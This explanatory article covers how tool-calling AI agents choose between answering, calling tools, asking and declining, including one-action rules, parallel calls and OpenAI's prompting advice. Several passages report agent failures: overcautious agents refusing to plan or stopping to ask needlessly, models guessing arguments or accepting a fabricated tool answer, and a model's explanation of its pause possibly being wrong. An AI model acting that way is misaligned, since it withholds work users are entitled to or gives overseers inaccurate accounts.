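# When tool-calling AI agents should ask, act or answer, and how system prompts govern the choice

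## What can a tool-calling agent do at each turn?

A tool-calling agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. Without tools, a language model can only read and write text, so it could describe how to rebook a flight but not rebook it. Tools connect the model to something outside the conversation, such as a customer database, a search engine or the files on a laptop. At every step the agent can answer, use a tool, ask the user a question, or tell the user that it cannot do the job. A wrong choice may only irritate the user, as when the agent asks for information that is already in the database, or it may cost money, as when the agent guesses and cancels the wrong ticket. The companies that build agents try to steer the choice through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's messages.

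### The loop

Suppose an airline puts an agent on its website, and a signed-in customer types "move my Friday flight to Monday". The agent has three tools: `find_bookings` lists the customer's bookings, `search_flights` lists the flights on a given route and date, and `change_booking` moves a booking to another flight.

The model receives the customer's message as part of a much longer text, which the program around the model, known as the harness, assembles from the system prompt, descriptions of the tools and the conversation so far. The system prompt might include instructions to be brief, to discuss only travel and never to change a booking without the customer's agreement. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this assembly for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where each message also has a role that determines its priority, with the developer's messages ranking above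 the user's.

Developers describe each tool in a fixed format, a schema. The one for `change_booking` could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "change_booking",
  "description": "Move an existing booking to another flight.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "booking_number": {"type": "string"},
      "new_flight": {"type": "string", "description": "Flight number and date"}
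    },
    "required": ["booking_number", "new_flight"]
  }
}
```

The model infers the tool's purpose from the plain-English descriptions. The `required` line means every call must contain a booking number and a new flight, and the customer has given neither.

The model then writes a message to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request with the name of a tool and its arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits the request, and the developer's code (or Anthropic's servers, for a few tools such as web search) runs the tool and returns the result. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a response with no tool call.

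For the airline customer, a good sequence would be:

1. The model calls `find_bookings`. The harness returns one Friday booking, number QX7T2M, from Dublin to Rome.
2. The model calls `search_flights` for Dublin to Rome on Monday. Two flights have seats, at 07:15 and 19:40, and neither costs more than the old one.
3. The model writes to the customer: it can move the booking to either flight at no extra charge, so which one should it book?
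4. The customer replies "the evening one". The model calls `change_booking` with QX7T2M and the 19:40 flight.
5. The model tells the customer that the booking has moved.

Each of these five model responses is a *turn*, which ends when the model hands control to a tool or to the user. All the turns between two user messages make up a *run*, so steps 1 to 3 form one run and steps 4 and 5 form another.

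Published sources define "turn" differently. Bolin uses it for everything from the user's input to the agent's reply, and notes that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls. In its guide to building agents on Claude, Anthropic counts each pass through the loop as a turn. Its example agent fixes failing tests in four turns: it runs the tests, reads the files, edits one of them and re-runs the tests, then reports success. GitHub's *The agent loop* does the same, with one model call per turn. A cap of two turns would stop Anthropic's example agent before it edited anything, whereas two turns in Bolin's sense would cover two complete user requests. An instruction to ask "at most one question per turn" is similarly ambiguous.

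### Four choices

Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, write the agent's options as a set:

A = {DIRECT, TOOL, ASK, UNABLE}

They take the four options from When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether models pick the right one. The right option depends on the state at turn *t*, which they write as *s*ₜ = (*h*ₜ, *T*), where *h*ₜ is the history of the conversation and tool results so far, and *T* is the set of available tools with their schemas. The customer's request to move a flight therefore calls for a tool at step 1 and a question at step 3. If the developers had left out `change_booking`, the agent would have to say that it could not make the change.

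An agent should answer directly when it already has the information it needs, from its training or from earlier in the conversation. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives stable knowledge, creative tasks and conversational exchanges as the typical cases. An airline's agent can explain what a codeshare flight is without a database lookup, but it needs one to check whether the 19:40 still has seats, because its training can't include current seat availability.

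A tool call is right when the task needs fresh or private data, or an action in the world, and the agent has both a suitable tool and the arguments for it. Models sometimes call a tool without those arguments. *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked a model to play music on Spotify but gave neither the song name nor the device ID. The model called the tool anyway, when it should have asked for them.

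The agent should ask when it lacks a fact that would change what it does and that only the user can provide. It should decline when no available tool can do the job, or when the developer's rules forbid it. The second case is easy to overlook because a tool may be able to do what the rules forbid. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop under a written policy. One airline customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking instead. The tools return errors for some policy violations, but not all. For instance, the baggage allowance depends on the customer's membership tier and cabin class, and the agent has to work out for itself how many bags to charge for.

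Studies also differ in which wrong choices they count. Zhou and colleagues define a "tool-calling decision failure" as either calling a tool when one of the other three options was right, or answering directly when a tool call was right. This excludes other poor choices, such as asking the customer for a booking number the agent could have looked up, or answering when it should have asked. The definition suits a paper about tool calls, but a low failure rate doesn't show that an agent asks well.

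Developers can change how readily a model chooses each option by editing the system prompt. Anthropic reports that adding "Use the tools to investigate before responding" makes Claude call tools more often, and that "Always call a tool first before responding" has a stronger effect. Developers can also remove options. OpenAI's guide to function calling (another name for tool calling) describes a setting that requires the model to call at least one tool or prevents it from calling any. By default, a model can also write a message and call a tool in the same response, or call several tools at once. Some developers forbid this with a one-action rule.

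### Facts a tool can supply and facts only the user has

The request "Move my Friday flight to Monday" is underspecified, meaning that it lacks information the agent needs to carry it out correctly. It isn't the customer's job to provide most of that information.

| Missing fact | Where the agent can get it |
|---|---|
| Booking number | `find_bookings` |
| Which Monday flights have seats | `search_flights` |
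| Difference in price | `search_flights` |
| Whether this fare allows changes | `find_bookings`, read together with the airline's policy |
| Morning or evening | The customer |
| Whether a higher fare is acceptable | The customer |

OpenAI makes the same distinction in its instructions for Codex's planning mode. The revision titled *Improve plan mode prompt (#9968)* requires the agent to explore first when a fact is discoverable, and *plan prompt (#9975)* has it ask early about preferences and trade-offs, which are not discoverable.

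What the agent has to ask depends on what its tools can look up. If the airline stored each customer's preferred departure times, the agent could look up "morning or evening" as well, although a stored preference is only a hint about what someone wants this Monday. The results of a lookup can also make a question unnecessary or create a new one. If only one flight to Rome had seats on Monday, the agent wouldn't need to ask about the time of day. If the customer had two bookings for Friday, the agent would have to ask which one to move, and it could name both instead of asking for a booking number. This is a good reason to look first and ask afterwards, at least when a lookup takes little effort.

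Even when an argument is marked as required, a model may guess its value instead of asking the user. Anthropic's documentation, as of October 2026, gives the example of a weather tool that requires a location and a user who types only "What's the weather?". Claude Opus models are much more likely to notice the gap and ask, while Claude Sonnet models may either ask or guess a location such as New York. The schema can ensure that the argument is present and has the right form, but not that the value is true, so an invented booking number of the right length would pass the same check as QX7T2M.

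Developers can avoid some of these gaps when they design the tools. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has. The airline's customer has signed in, so the harness can add the customer number to the `find_bookings` call, and the model does not need to supply it.

### Two ways of asking

An agent can ask its question in an ordinary message, as in step 3 above. The message contains no tool call, so the loop stops and the run ends. Bolin notes that the last message of a run is often the answer to the request but can also be a follow-up question. In both cases the harness receives the same signal, that the model has stopped calling tools. This does no harm when a person is reading the conversation, but when the agent is working unattended, say on an overnight job, a question can leave the work half done while the surrounding software records a normal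 finish.

The other way is an ask tool, which only puts a question to the user and returns the reply. Anthropic's guide to handling user input describes one called `AskUserQuestion`. The model writes one to four questions, each with two to four possible answers, and the developer's application displays them. Execution pauses until the user responds, then resumes with the reply returned to the model like any other tool result. Google has added a similar tool to its coding agent. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* says one use is asking where a hidden configuration file is.

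With an ask tool, the airline agent would show the customer "07:15 or 19:40?" as a pair of buttons, and steps 1 to 5 would form a single run. The tool also makes it easy for the developer to count, log or switch off questions. A developer can switch them off by accident, because a Claude agent restricted to a fixed list of tools loses this way of asking unless the list includes `AskUserQuestion`.

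A clarifying question and a permission request look similar to the user, but they come from different parts of the system. The model generates a clarifying question before it acts, to find out what the user wants. In Anthropic's system, the harness generates a permission request after the model has chosen an action, such as deleting a file, and tries to use a tool that the developer's rules have not already cleared.

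### Reading, writing and undoing

How much a wrong guess matters depends on what the tool does. `find_bookings` and `search_flights` only read data, so an agent that searches for flights on the wrong Monday loses a little time and can search again. `change_booking` alters the airline's records, so a mistake affects the customer's actual booking. Yao and colleagues divide their airline tools in the same way, into six that write to the database and seven that do not. Under their scoring, an agent passes if it leaves the database in the one correct state and gives the customer the information they needed in its messages, no matter how many lookups it made.

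Harnesses also often treat read-only tools differently from tools that modify something. Anthropic's harness can run several read-only tools at once, but it runs modifying tools one at a time so that they don't conflict.

OpenAI's published rules for its models focus mainly on write actions. In a March 2026 account of its approach, OpenAI explained that agents should fill in missing details on their own but carefully control real-world side effects. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To reduce the risk of such mistakes, the model should identify which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about the user's intent, and ask where appropriate.

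Not all writes are easy to reverse. An agent that moves a customer to the wrong Monday flight can move them again if the right flight still has seats and the airline charges no fee for a second change. But an agent cannot recall an email or restore a deleted file that nobody backed up. Sometimes a rule, rather than a technical limit, prevents the reversal. In the shop that Yao and colleagues simulate, a customer can modify a pending order only once, so an agent that guesses the wrong colour cannot modify the order again.

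## Why do some system prompts allow only one action per turn?

*Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reprints in full the policy that the airline agent in τ-bench has to follow. Most of the policy covers bookings, baggage and refunds, but under one rule the agent should "only make one tool call at a time" and must not write to the customer in the same turn as a tool call.

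This one-action rule caps tool calls at one per turn and bans mixing calls with messages. An agent breaks the cap if it looks up two bookings in one turn, and it breaks the ban if it writes "Let me check that for you" while looking up a single booking. Developers can enforce the cap, but not the ban, with a setting in the API, the interface through which their code reaches the model.

The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, has a shorter version of the rule. Its system message, which *CarryOn* (2026) reprints, lets the agent either send a message or make a tool call in each turn, and adds: "You cannot do both at the same time." The simulated customer in τ²-bench also has tools, and *τ²-Bench* (2025) applies the same rule to the language model that plays the customer. If the agent asks for several actions at once, the customer must reply that it can only do one at a time.

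Other developers prefer several actions per turn. A prompt in *Δτ-Bench* (2026) tells an agent that requesting several independent actions in a turn is "cheaper and strongly preferred over one action per turn". That agent only searches a catalogue of tools on behalf of another agent, so a wasted action uses up some of its budget but does no other harm.

### The thought-action-observation loop

The pattern goes back to ReAct, a prompting method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022, two years before Yao co-wrote τ-bench. The name is short for "reasoning and acting". A ReAct agent writes a thought, chooses an action and reads an observation, which is the result of the action, and then starts again with a new thought. Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, write this kind of run as a sequence:

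⟨*X*, (*R*₁, *A*₁, *O*₁), …, (*R*ₜ₋₁, *A*ₜ₋₁, *O*ₜ₋₁), (*R*ₜ, *Ŷ*)⟩

Here *X* is the system prompt and the user's question, each *R* is a piece of reasoning, each *A* is a single tool call, each *O* is its result, and *Ŷ* is the final answer at step *t*. For the customer who wants to move a Friday flight, *A*₁ would be the call to `find_bookings` and *O*₁ the booking from Dublin to Rome. Every step has one action, and the reasoning can draw on all earlier results.

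Yao and colleagues fit conversation into the same scheme in τ-bench, where a message to the customer is also an action and the customer's reply is the observation that follows. The one-action rule keeps the sequence simple, because a turn with both a message and a tool call would contain two actions with two observations, one from a person and one from a database.

In many ReAct-style prompts, the model writes its actions as ordinary text under fixed labels. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) still uses this format, with one line for the tool's name, one for its input and one for the observation. The harness searches the text for the labels, runs the tool and fills in the observation with the result.

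### A turn that asks and books

Suppose the airline agent finds Monday flights at 07:15 and 19:40. It asks "Which one would you like?" and, in the same turn, calls `change_booking` for the 07:15 flight.

1. The harness finds a tool call in the response and runs it. The booking moves to the 07:15 before the customer can answer.
2. The customer may not even see the question, because some harnesses don't display text that comes with a tool call. In τ²-bench, for instance, whatever the simulated customer writes while making a call never reaches the agent.
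3. The model receives the result and writes that the booking has moved.
4. The customer, who wanted the evening flight, has to ask for another change, if one is still possible.

The ban on mixing messages and tool calls rules out this turn. But the agent could still book the 07:15 without asking, since a turn with one call and no message complies with the rule. The τ-bench policy separately requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit "yes" before any change to the booking database. The ban on mixing supports this requirement, because asking for confirmation is useless if the agent goes ahead with the action in the same turn.

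The danger also depends on the action. If the agent asked "Morning or evening?" while calling `search_flights`, the search would be useful whatever the customer answered. A question and a call conflict only when the call depends on the answer, and the conflict is serious only when the call is hard to undo. A blanket ban on mixing them also forbids harmless combinations, but it means the model doesn't have to judge which calls are safe.

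### Using the last result

Another reason for the rule is that the agent sees each result before it chooses the next call. Some tasks require this. For example, the airline agent can't search for the right route until `find_bookings` has returned it.

Other calls don't depend on each other. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, train an agent to identify which calls do and which don't. Before it acts, the agent draws a graph of its planned calls, with an arrow from one call to another if the second needs an output of the first or a change that the first makes. It simultaneously runs every call with no incoming arrow, removes those calls from the graph, and repeats until none are left. The three airline calls form a chain, so this method would also run them one at a time. Searches for flights on five different days have no arrows between them, so all five could run at once.

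For training, Yue and colleagues had language models label the dependencies among 50,011 tools. They found 43,087 strong dependencies, where one tool requires the other, and 104,416 weaker ones, where the order is conditional or preferable. About 17,000 tools had no dependency on any other. Their 4-billion-parameter agent had a higher average success rate on two tool-use benchmarks than systems built on GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025. The gains were biggest on tasks that needed several tools.

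Models struggle with chains of dependent calls. In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025), GPT-5 succeeded on nearly 90% of tasks with ten core functions when the dependencies were one level deep, but on fewer than 30% when they were four to eight levels deep.

### Tracing errors and reading the output

Allowing only one call per turn makes it easy to see which action caused which result, and the developer doesn't have to decide what happens if, say, the second of four calls fails. In Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, each call has an identifier, which the developer's code must attach to the matching result. If the code skips a call because an earlier one failed, it must still return an error for the skipped call, with a short explanation. These requirements solve most of the tracing problem without a one-action rule.

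The order of calls is harder to handle. Suppose the model moves the customer to the 19:40 and adds a bag to the same booking in one turn. If the harness runs both calls at once, the result may depend on which finishes first, a problem programmers call a race condition. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) notes that some model providers encourage developers to run calls concurrently but don't specify how to handle partial failures or races. Anthropic leaves the order to the developer, but for tools that operate a computer or browser, it requires the harness to run the calls in order and stop at the first failure.

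The last reason is technical simplicity. *Factored Agents* (2025) contains a prompt for τ-bench in which one model describes its tool call in plain English for another to read. The prompt tells the model to use one tool at a time and to return a single paragraph "and nothing else". A program that expects one request in a fixed format could mishandle extra text or a second call. This reason matters much less now that modern APIs return each call as a separate structured item, and OpenAI advises developers to write code that assumes several calls in a response.

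Older, simpler harnesses are still in use, however. In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026), the harness runs only the first call if the model writes several. The prompt is also inconsistent, because it includes the τ²-bench rule but the standard template for the model, Qwen2.5, adds that the model may call "one or more functions".

### Prompt rules and API settings

A rule in the system prompt is only an instruction, and a model can ignore it. In a τ-bench conversation that Liu and colleagues print, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, broke the one-action rule several times by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. One of these messages was "Let me look up your user details to find your reservation." The breaches did no harm, and Liu and colleagues chose the conversation to show the model's failures on more complicated parts of the policy.

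An API setting is more reliable but covers less. When OpenAI's `parallel_tool_calls` is set to false, the model calls "exactly zero or one tool" in a response. Anthropic's equivalent, `disable_parallel_tool_use`, limits the model to at most one call if it can choose whether to use a tool, and ensures exactly one if the developer forces it to use a tool. Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, don't support forced tool use, so for them the setting can only ensure at most one call.

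These settings override the prompt. In an example from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, a developer switches off parallel calls and asks GPT-4.1 mini to call a tool twice, but the model makes only one call.

Neither setting stops the model from writing a message alongside its one call. An example response in Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, as of June 2025, contains both text and a request for the weather. The settings also don't limit the number of calls in a run, since the model can make another call as soon as it has the previous result.

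| Method | Two calls in one turn | A message and a call in one turn |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system prompt | Possible if the model ignores the rule | Possible if the model ignores the rule |
| OpenAI's or Anthropic's API setting | Impossible | Possible |
| Harness that runs only the first call | The model can write both, but only one runs | Depends on how the harness treats the text |

A developer who wants to enforce both restrictions needs to use the harness, which could reject any response that mixes text and a call and ask the model to try again. The developer could also turn messages into tool calls. The airline agent in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) has to question the customer through a tool called `ask_question` or another that displays a form, rather than in ordinary text. With such tools and a cap of one call per response, the agent could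 either ask or act in a turn, but the harness would still have to discard any stray text.

### What the rule costs

Suppose an agent needs five independent lookups. The model takes 3 seconds to write a call, and each tool takes 2 seconds to return a result. With one call per turn, the agent needs

5 × (3 + 2) = 25 seconds.

If the model writes all five calls in one turn and the harness runs them together, it needs

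3 + 2 = 5 seconds.

These numbers are illustrative. Five calls take somewhat longer to write than one, and the harness has to wait for the slowest tool. Both totals also exclude the time the model takes to write its answer. If each lookup depended on the one before, parallel calls would save no time and both agents would take 25 seconds.

The conversation that Liu and colleagues print includes a small example of this delay. The customer had forgotten the reservation number, and their profile listed two reservations. Claude Sonnet 4 looked up the first, which was for a different trip, and then the second. Requesting both at once would have saved 5 seconds at the speeds above, but the second lookup would have been unnecessary if the first reservation had been the right one.

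Extra turns also cost money, because the model has to process the whole conversation again each time. With a conversation of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), five turns use at least 50,000 tokens of input, while a single turn uses 10,000. Caching lowers the bill, because providers charge less for text the model has processed recently. Anthropic's *Encouraging parallel tool calls with a batch tool* (2025) suggests a "batch tool" for models that call tools one at a time. Its only purpose is to hold several calls to other tools. An agent with a batch tool could make all five lookups at once and still respect a cap of one call per turn, so a developer who relies on the cap for safety shouldn't provide the tool.

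### Experiments with parallel calls

Lin and colleagues measured the difference in February 2026 on 100 tasks from BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web. They used GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and, before each turn, inserted a message specifying how many calls to make.

| | One call per turn | Three calls per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 66% | 68% |
| Average number of turns | 45.7 | 23.8 |
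| Average time per task | 1,523 seconds | 904 seconds |
| Cost of 100 tasks | $102.50 | $65.70 |

Three calls per turn made the agent about 40% faster and 36% cheaper. Accuracy differed by two tasks out of 100, which could easily be chance. More calls did not always help. With the same limit of 100 turns, accuracy was 60% with five calls per turn and 63% with eight. But when the agent had only ten turns, eight calls per turn raised accuracy from 44% to 56%.

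The best schedule dropped from three calls per turn to two and then one, and scored 74%. The reverse schedule scored 63%. This fits the idea that an agent should search widely at first, when it knows little and its searches don't depend on each other, and more carefully later. When the model chose the number of calls itself, with advice to make fewer as it got closer to an answer, it scored 72%.

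The researchers also read some of the runs and found cases where parallel calls helped the agent catch errors. In one, the agent needed a tuition fee from a PDF that its web tool failed to read, and the language model inside the tool made up an answer. The agent making one call per turn accepted it. The agent making parallel calls had requested the same information in several ways, noticed that the answers disagreed, and searched again. Seeing each result before making the next call is therefore not always safer, because an agent with only one result has nothing to compare it with.

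The gains are smaller in programming. Feng and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs from real software projects. The agent fixed 79.0% of them whether the harness ran its calls in sequence or in parallel, and the parallel version was only 1.04 times as fast. But the model could write several calls in one turn in both versions, so the comparison measures only the time saved by running tools together. It leaves out the turns that a strict one-action rule would add, so it probably understates how much such a rule would slow the agent.

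### Programs and background calls

Two newer features of OpenAI's models depart further from the one-action rule. The first, programmatic tool calling, arrived with GPT-5.6 in 2026. The model writes a short program that calls tools, and the results go to the program instead of the model. Suppose the airline's customer asks which day next week has the cheapest flight to Rome. An agent limited to one call per turn would need seven turns to search all seven days, but with a program it could search them, compare the prices and return the cheapest in one turn.

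Errors remain traceable because every call is labelled with the program that made it, and the developer's code still runs the developer's own tools. But the model can't look at each result and change course. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* therefore recommends direct calls when each result should influence the next decision, and by default for writes and actions that need approval. An airline that followed this advice would let programs call `search_flights` but not `change_booking`.

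*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with ordinary calls on 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Programs did as well or better with 11 of them. Programs also handled larger batches. Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop ordinary calls when a task required about 70 at once, but with a program it made all 100 in the largest test. However, programs scored 14.1 percentage points lower on average in the two standard categories of parallel tasks, partly because three older OpenAI models formatted their code incorrectly.

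The same study shows why a model may need to see intermediate results. Some of its tasks were chains in which each call used the result of the one before. The tools in the programs only recorded their inputs and returned no real results, so the models filled in the intermediate values themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96% with programs and 81% with ordinary calls. The higher score doesn't show that programs handle real chains well, because a model can work out the area of a square without a tool but has to look up a customer's booking number.

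The second feature, asynchronous tool calling, came with GPT-6 Astra. Normally the model has to wait for a tool's result before continuing, but with an asynchronous tool it can keep working and receive the result later. In the example from OpenAI's *Async tool calling*, a user asks for the weather in Paris and for three things to pack for any city trip. The model starts the weather lookup and answers the packing question in the same response, which the τ-bench rule would forbid.

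Feng and colleagues built a similar system for models without this feature. Their harness answers each call immediately with a placeholder, which the model can use in later calls, and replaces it when the real result arrives. They give the greatest possible speed-up as

*R* = (*T*_LLM + *T*_tool) / max(*T*_LLM, *T*_cp)

where *T*_LLM is the total time the model spends writing, *T*_tool is the total time the tools take, and *T*_cp is the time taken by the longest chain of dependent tool calls. For the five lookups above, these are 15, 10 and 2 seconds, so *R* = 25/15, or about 1.7. This is less than the fivefold gain from writing all the calls in one turn, because the model still writes them one by one. On SWE-bench Lite the system was 1.40 times as fast as the original agent, with almost the same accuracy (79.3%).

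Asynchronous calls make it more important to know which steps depend on others. Feng and colleagues' harness runs tools one at a time unless the developer has declared what data each tool reads and changes. OpenAI leaves more to the model, and suggests giving it a "wait" tool to use when its next step needs a result that hasn't arrived. The model can also ask the user a question and keep working, as long as it waits for the reply before any step that needs it. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, if the model has started on the wrong thing, the user can send a correction while it is working. A correction can help during a long search, but it comes too late to stop a booking change the agent has already made.

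### One question per message

Some developers also limit the agent to one question per message. The one-action rule does not require this, since a message with five questions is still one action. The τ-bench policy calls for collecting several facts at a time. To book a flight, the agent has to ask for the type of trip, the origin and the destination, and then for each passenger's first name, last name and date of birth. For a family of five, that is 15 facts about the passengers alone, which would be tedious to ask for one by one. A form would be better.

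As with tool calls, the agent can combine questions when none depends on the answer to another. If the customer has two bookings for Friday, the agent should find out which one to move before it asks about morning or evening, because one of the routes may have only one flight on Monday. It can ask "Morning or evening?" and "Do you want to add a bag?" together. Separate messages add more delay than separate tool calls, because a person may take minutes to reply, while a tool takes seconds.

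Asking one question at a time makes the answers easier to interpret. If the agent asks "Shall I move you to the 19:40, and do you want to add a bag?" and the customer types "yes", the agent can't tell whether the customer has agreed to pay for a bag. One question per message is a sensible rule for confirmations, where the policy requires an explicit "yes" to a specific change, but it mostly adds delay when the agent is collecting names and dates.

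## What do developers tell their agents about asking, and how do deployed agents behave?

A one-action rule keeps an agent from asking and acting in the same turn, but the agent still has to decide whether to ask. Developers guide that decision through the system prompt, and model makers publish sample instructions that developers can adapt. OpenAI has revised its samples at least five times since August 2025. Some of its models ended tasks too early and others tended to stop and ask, so a prompt that corrected one model could make the next one behave worse.

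### OpenAI's advice from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI offered developers a prompt that came close to banning questions. The prompt appears in *GPT-5 for Coding*, a short sheet of tips, and includes the line "Do not ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions". The agent should choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it and write it down for the user to read afterwards. The stated reason is that the agent "can always adjust later", which is usually true of code because a programmer can go back to an earlier version. In the longer *GPT-5 prompting guide*, OpenAI recommends a fuller version to developers who want agents to be more autonomous and ask fewer clarifying questions. This version adds the line "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty".

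GPT-5.1, released later in 2025, sometimes ended long tasks before they were complete. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1* suggests making the agent "extremely biased for action". If the user asks "should we do x?" and the agent's answer is yes, it should go ahead and do x. But the guide's sample rules for a restaurant-booking tool include "Do NOT guess a reservation time or name" and require the agent to ask for whichever is missing. The two prompts suit different agents, since one edits code and the other makes a commitment to a restaurant in someone's name. A developer who used both in one system prompt would have to specify which takes priority.

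In 2026, with GPT-5.5, OpenAI replaced the near-ban on asking with a condition. In a sample prompt from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, the agent should prefer to make progress and ask only when the missing information "would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk". It should also keep the question narrow, and in a customer service sample it should "ask for the smallest missing field". For example, an airline agent that found two Friday bookings would ask which one to move, but wouldn't ask about the customer's other plans.

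OpenAI also advised developers to keep words such as ALWAYS and NEVER for true invariants, such as safety rules, and to use decision rules for judgment calls, including when to ask. It explains that older prompts spelled out the process because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* describes that model as interpreting prompts literally and thoroughly. Such a model, told to "ALWAYS ask which flight the customer wants", might ask a customer who had just typed "the 19:40, please". If the rule were "NEVER ask", it would have to guess which flight to book for a customer who had typed only "Monday". A decision rule such as "ask if the answer would change which flight you book or what the customer pays" handles both cases.

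GPT-5.6 followed in July 2026. OpenAI described it as proactive and persistent, so developers needed to set limits on what it did without asking. The suggested policy depends on what the user's request authorises:

- If the user asks for an answer, a review or a plan, the agent looks at the relevant material and reports back, but changes nothing.
- If the user asks for a change or a fix, the agent makes it locally and runs harmless checks without asking first.
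- The agent asks for confirmation before it writes to outside systems, destroys anything, buys anything or materially expands the task.

Under this policy, a customer who asks "why does my booking show the wrong date?" has authorised a lookup but not a correction.

GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem and can stop when the user expects it to carry on. OpenAI designed it to be a better collaborator, and reports that it is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption. In one of its prompts for curbing this tendency, OpenAI tells the agent to treat phrases such as "can you..." and "help me..." as instructions to do the work, rather than replying that it can and then waiting.

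Another prompt requires the agent to do all the work the user has already authorised before it asks for approval, because "The user should be approving a concrete, reviewable result." An airline agent that asked "Would you like me to look for flights on Monday?" would break this rule. It should search, compare the prices, and then ask the customer to approve a specific change. The prompt also lets the agent take read-only or reversible actions without permission.

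GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells the agent to take that step if it is authorised to. The agent should stop to ask only if the scope of the task changes significantly, something concrete blocks it, the user needs to make a decision, or the next action is irreversible or destructive. For other unclear details, it makes "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and states them. The GPT-5 prompt also had the agent record its assumptions, which is useful, but it treated every assumption as easy to correct.

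None of these guides reports how often agents ask questions with and without the suggested prompts, so only controlled tests can show how well the prompts work.

### Contradictory and repeated rules

An agent may also ask badly because its developer gave it conflicting rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 guide prints a prompt for an event-planning agent called GreenGather. One paragraph forbids clarifying questions unless absolutely necessary for safety or correctness, and lists headcount among the details the agent should assume. The next paragraph requires the agent to ask one to three questions if it doesn't know the date, the city or the approximate headcount, but makes an exception for users who sound rushed. When OpenAI tested the agent, it sometimes refused to propose a plan without asking more questions.

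OpenAI's method for repairing such a prompt has two steps. The developer first gives the model the prompt and a batch of failed conversations and asks which lines caused the failures. In a separate request, the developer then asks for small edits that resolve the conflicts. In GreenGather's case, an edit could remove headcount from one of the two lists.

Even when no rules conflict, repeating instructions such as "ask first" or "wait for approval" could make GPT-5.6 request approval needlessly, so OpenAI recommends stating each rule once and keeping the policy in one place. In a sample of its internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced token use by 41–66%. Those figures reflect every kind of trimming, including cuts to examples and tool descriptions, so they don't isolate the effect of repeating rules about asking.

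The conflicting rule may be outside the system prompt, because coding agents also read instruction files, such as a project's `AGENTS.md` and "skills", which are written procedures for particular tasks. GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to these files than earlier models, and an unclear line in one of them can make it pause early. OpenAI suggests a prompt that tells the model to name the file and quote the line whenever a skill leads it to ask for permission. The developer can then check that line, although the model's account of why it paused may be wrong.

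### Clarifying questions in OpenAI's Model Spec

A developer can copy or ignore the sample prompts. OpenAI's Model Spec sets the default behavior when the developer has given no instruction and limits what the developer can change.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours in the first version of the spec, from 2024. That version also had a setting called `interactive`, which allowed for the possibility that nobody was there to reply. According to a copy of the text, DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, the model would by default write in a chatty style with clarifying questions when the setting was on, and would keep formatting to a minimum and not chat when it was off.

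By February 2025, the advice to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions was a guideline, according to the list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines are the easiest instructions in the Spec to override, because context alone can override them. For example, a user who writes "I'm going to bed, have this finished by morning" has arguably overridden the guideline on clarifying questions without mentioning questions.

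In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives a related section, on interpreting instructions, root status, which means no developer or user can override it. If the user's intent is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, and state its assumptions. An agent should be more cautious and minimise any irreversible harm that a misunderstanding could cause. If the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not", the model should lean towards asking before any action that could do serious harm. Under OpenAI's ranking, an agent that receives the message "do cancel my Rome flight, I still need it" should check before it cancels anything, even if its developer wrote "never stop when you encounter uncertainty".

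The Spec is also meant to reduce the number of questions. The model should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. For longer tasks, the model and the user should agree on a "scope of autonomy", which sets what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must pause. In OpenAI's example, a user is planning a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model sends one message with its plan: non-stop flights from San Francisco, three nights near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and all reservations within 24 hours. Once the user agrees, the agent can make the bookings without asking about each one. If the trip came to $4,200, it would have to ask again, even if that were a very good price.

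OpenAI does not have its agents confirm every step because users who face many trivial confirmations may start to approve everything automatically. A trivial question therefore wastes the user's time and can make them less careful with the next one.

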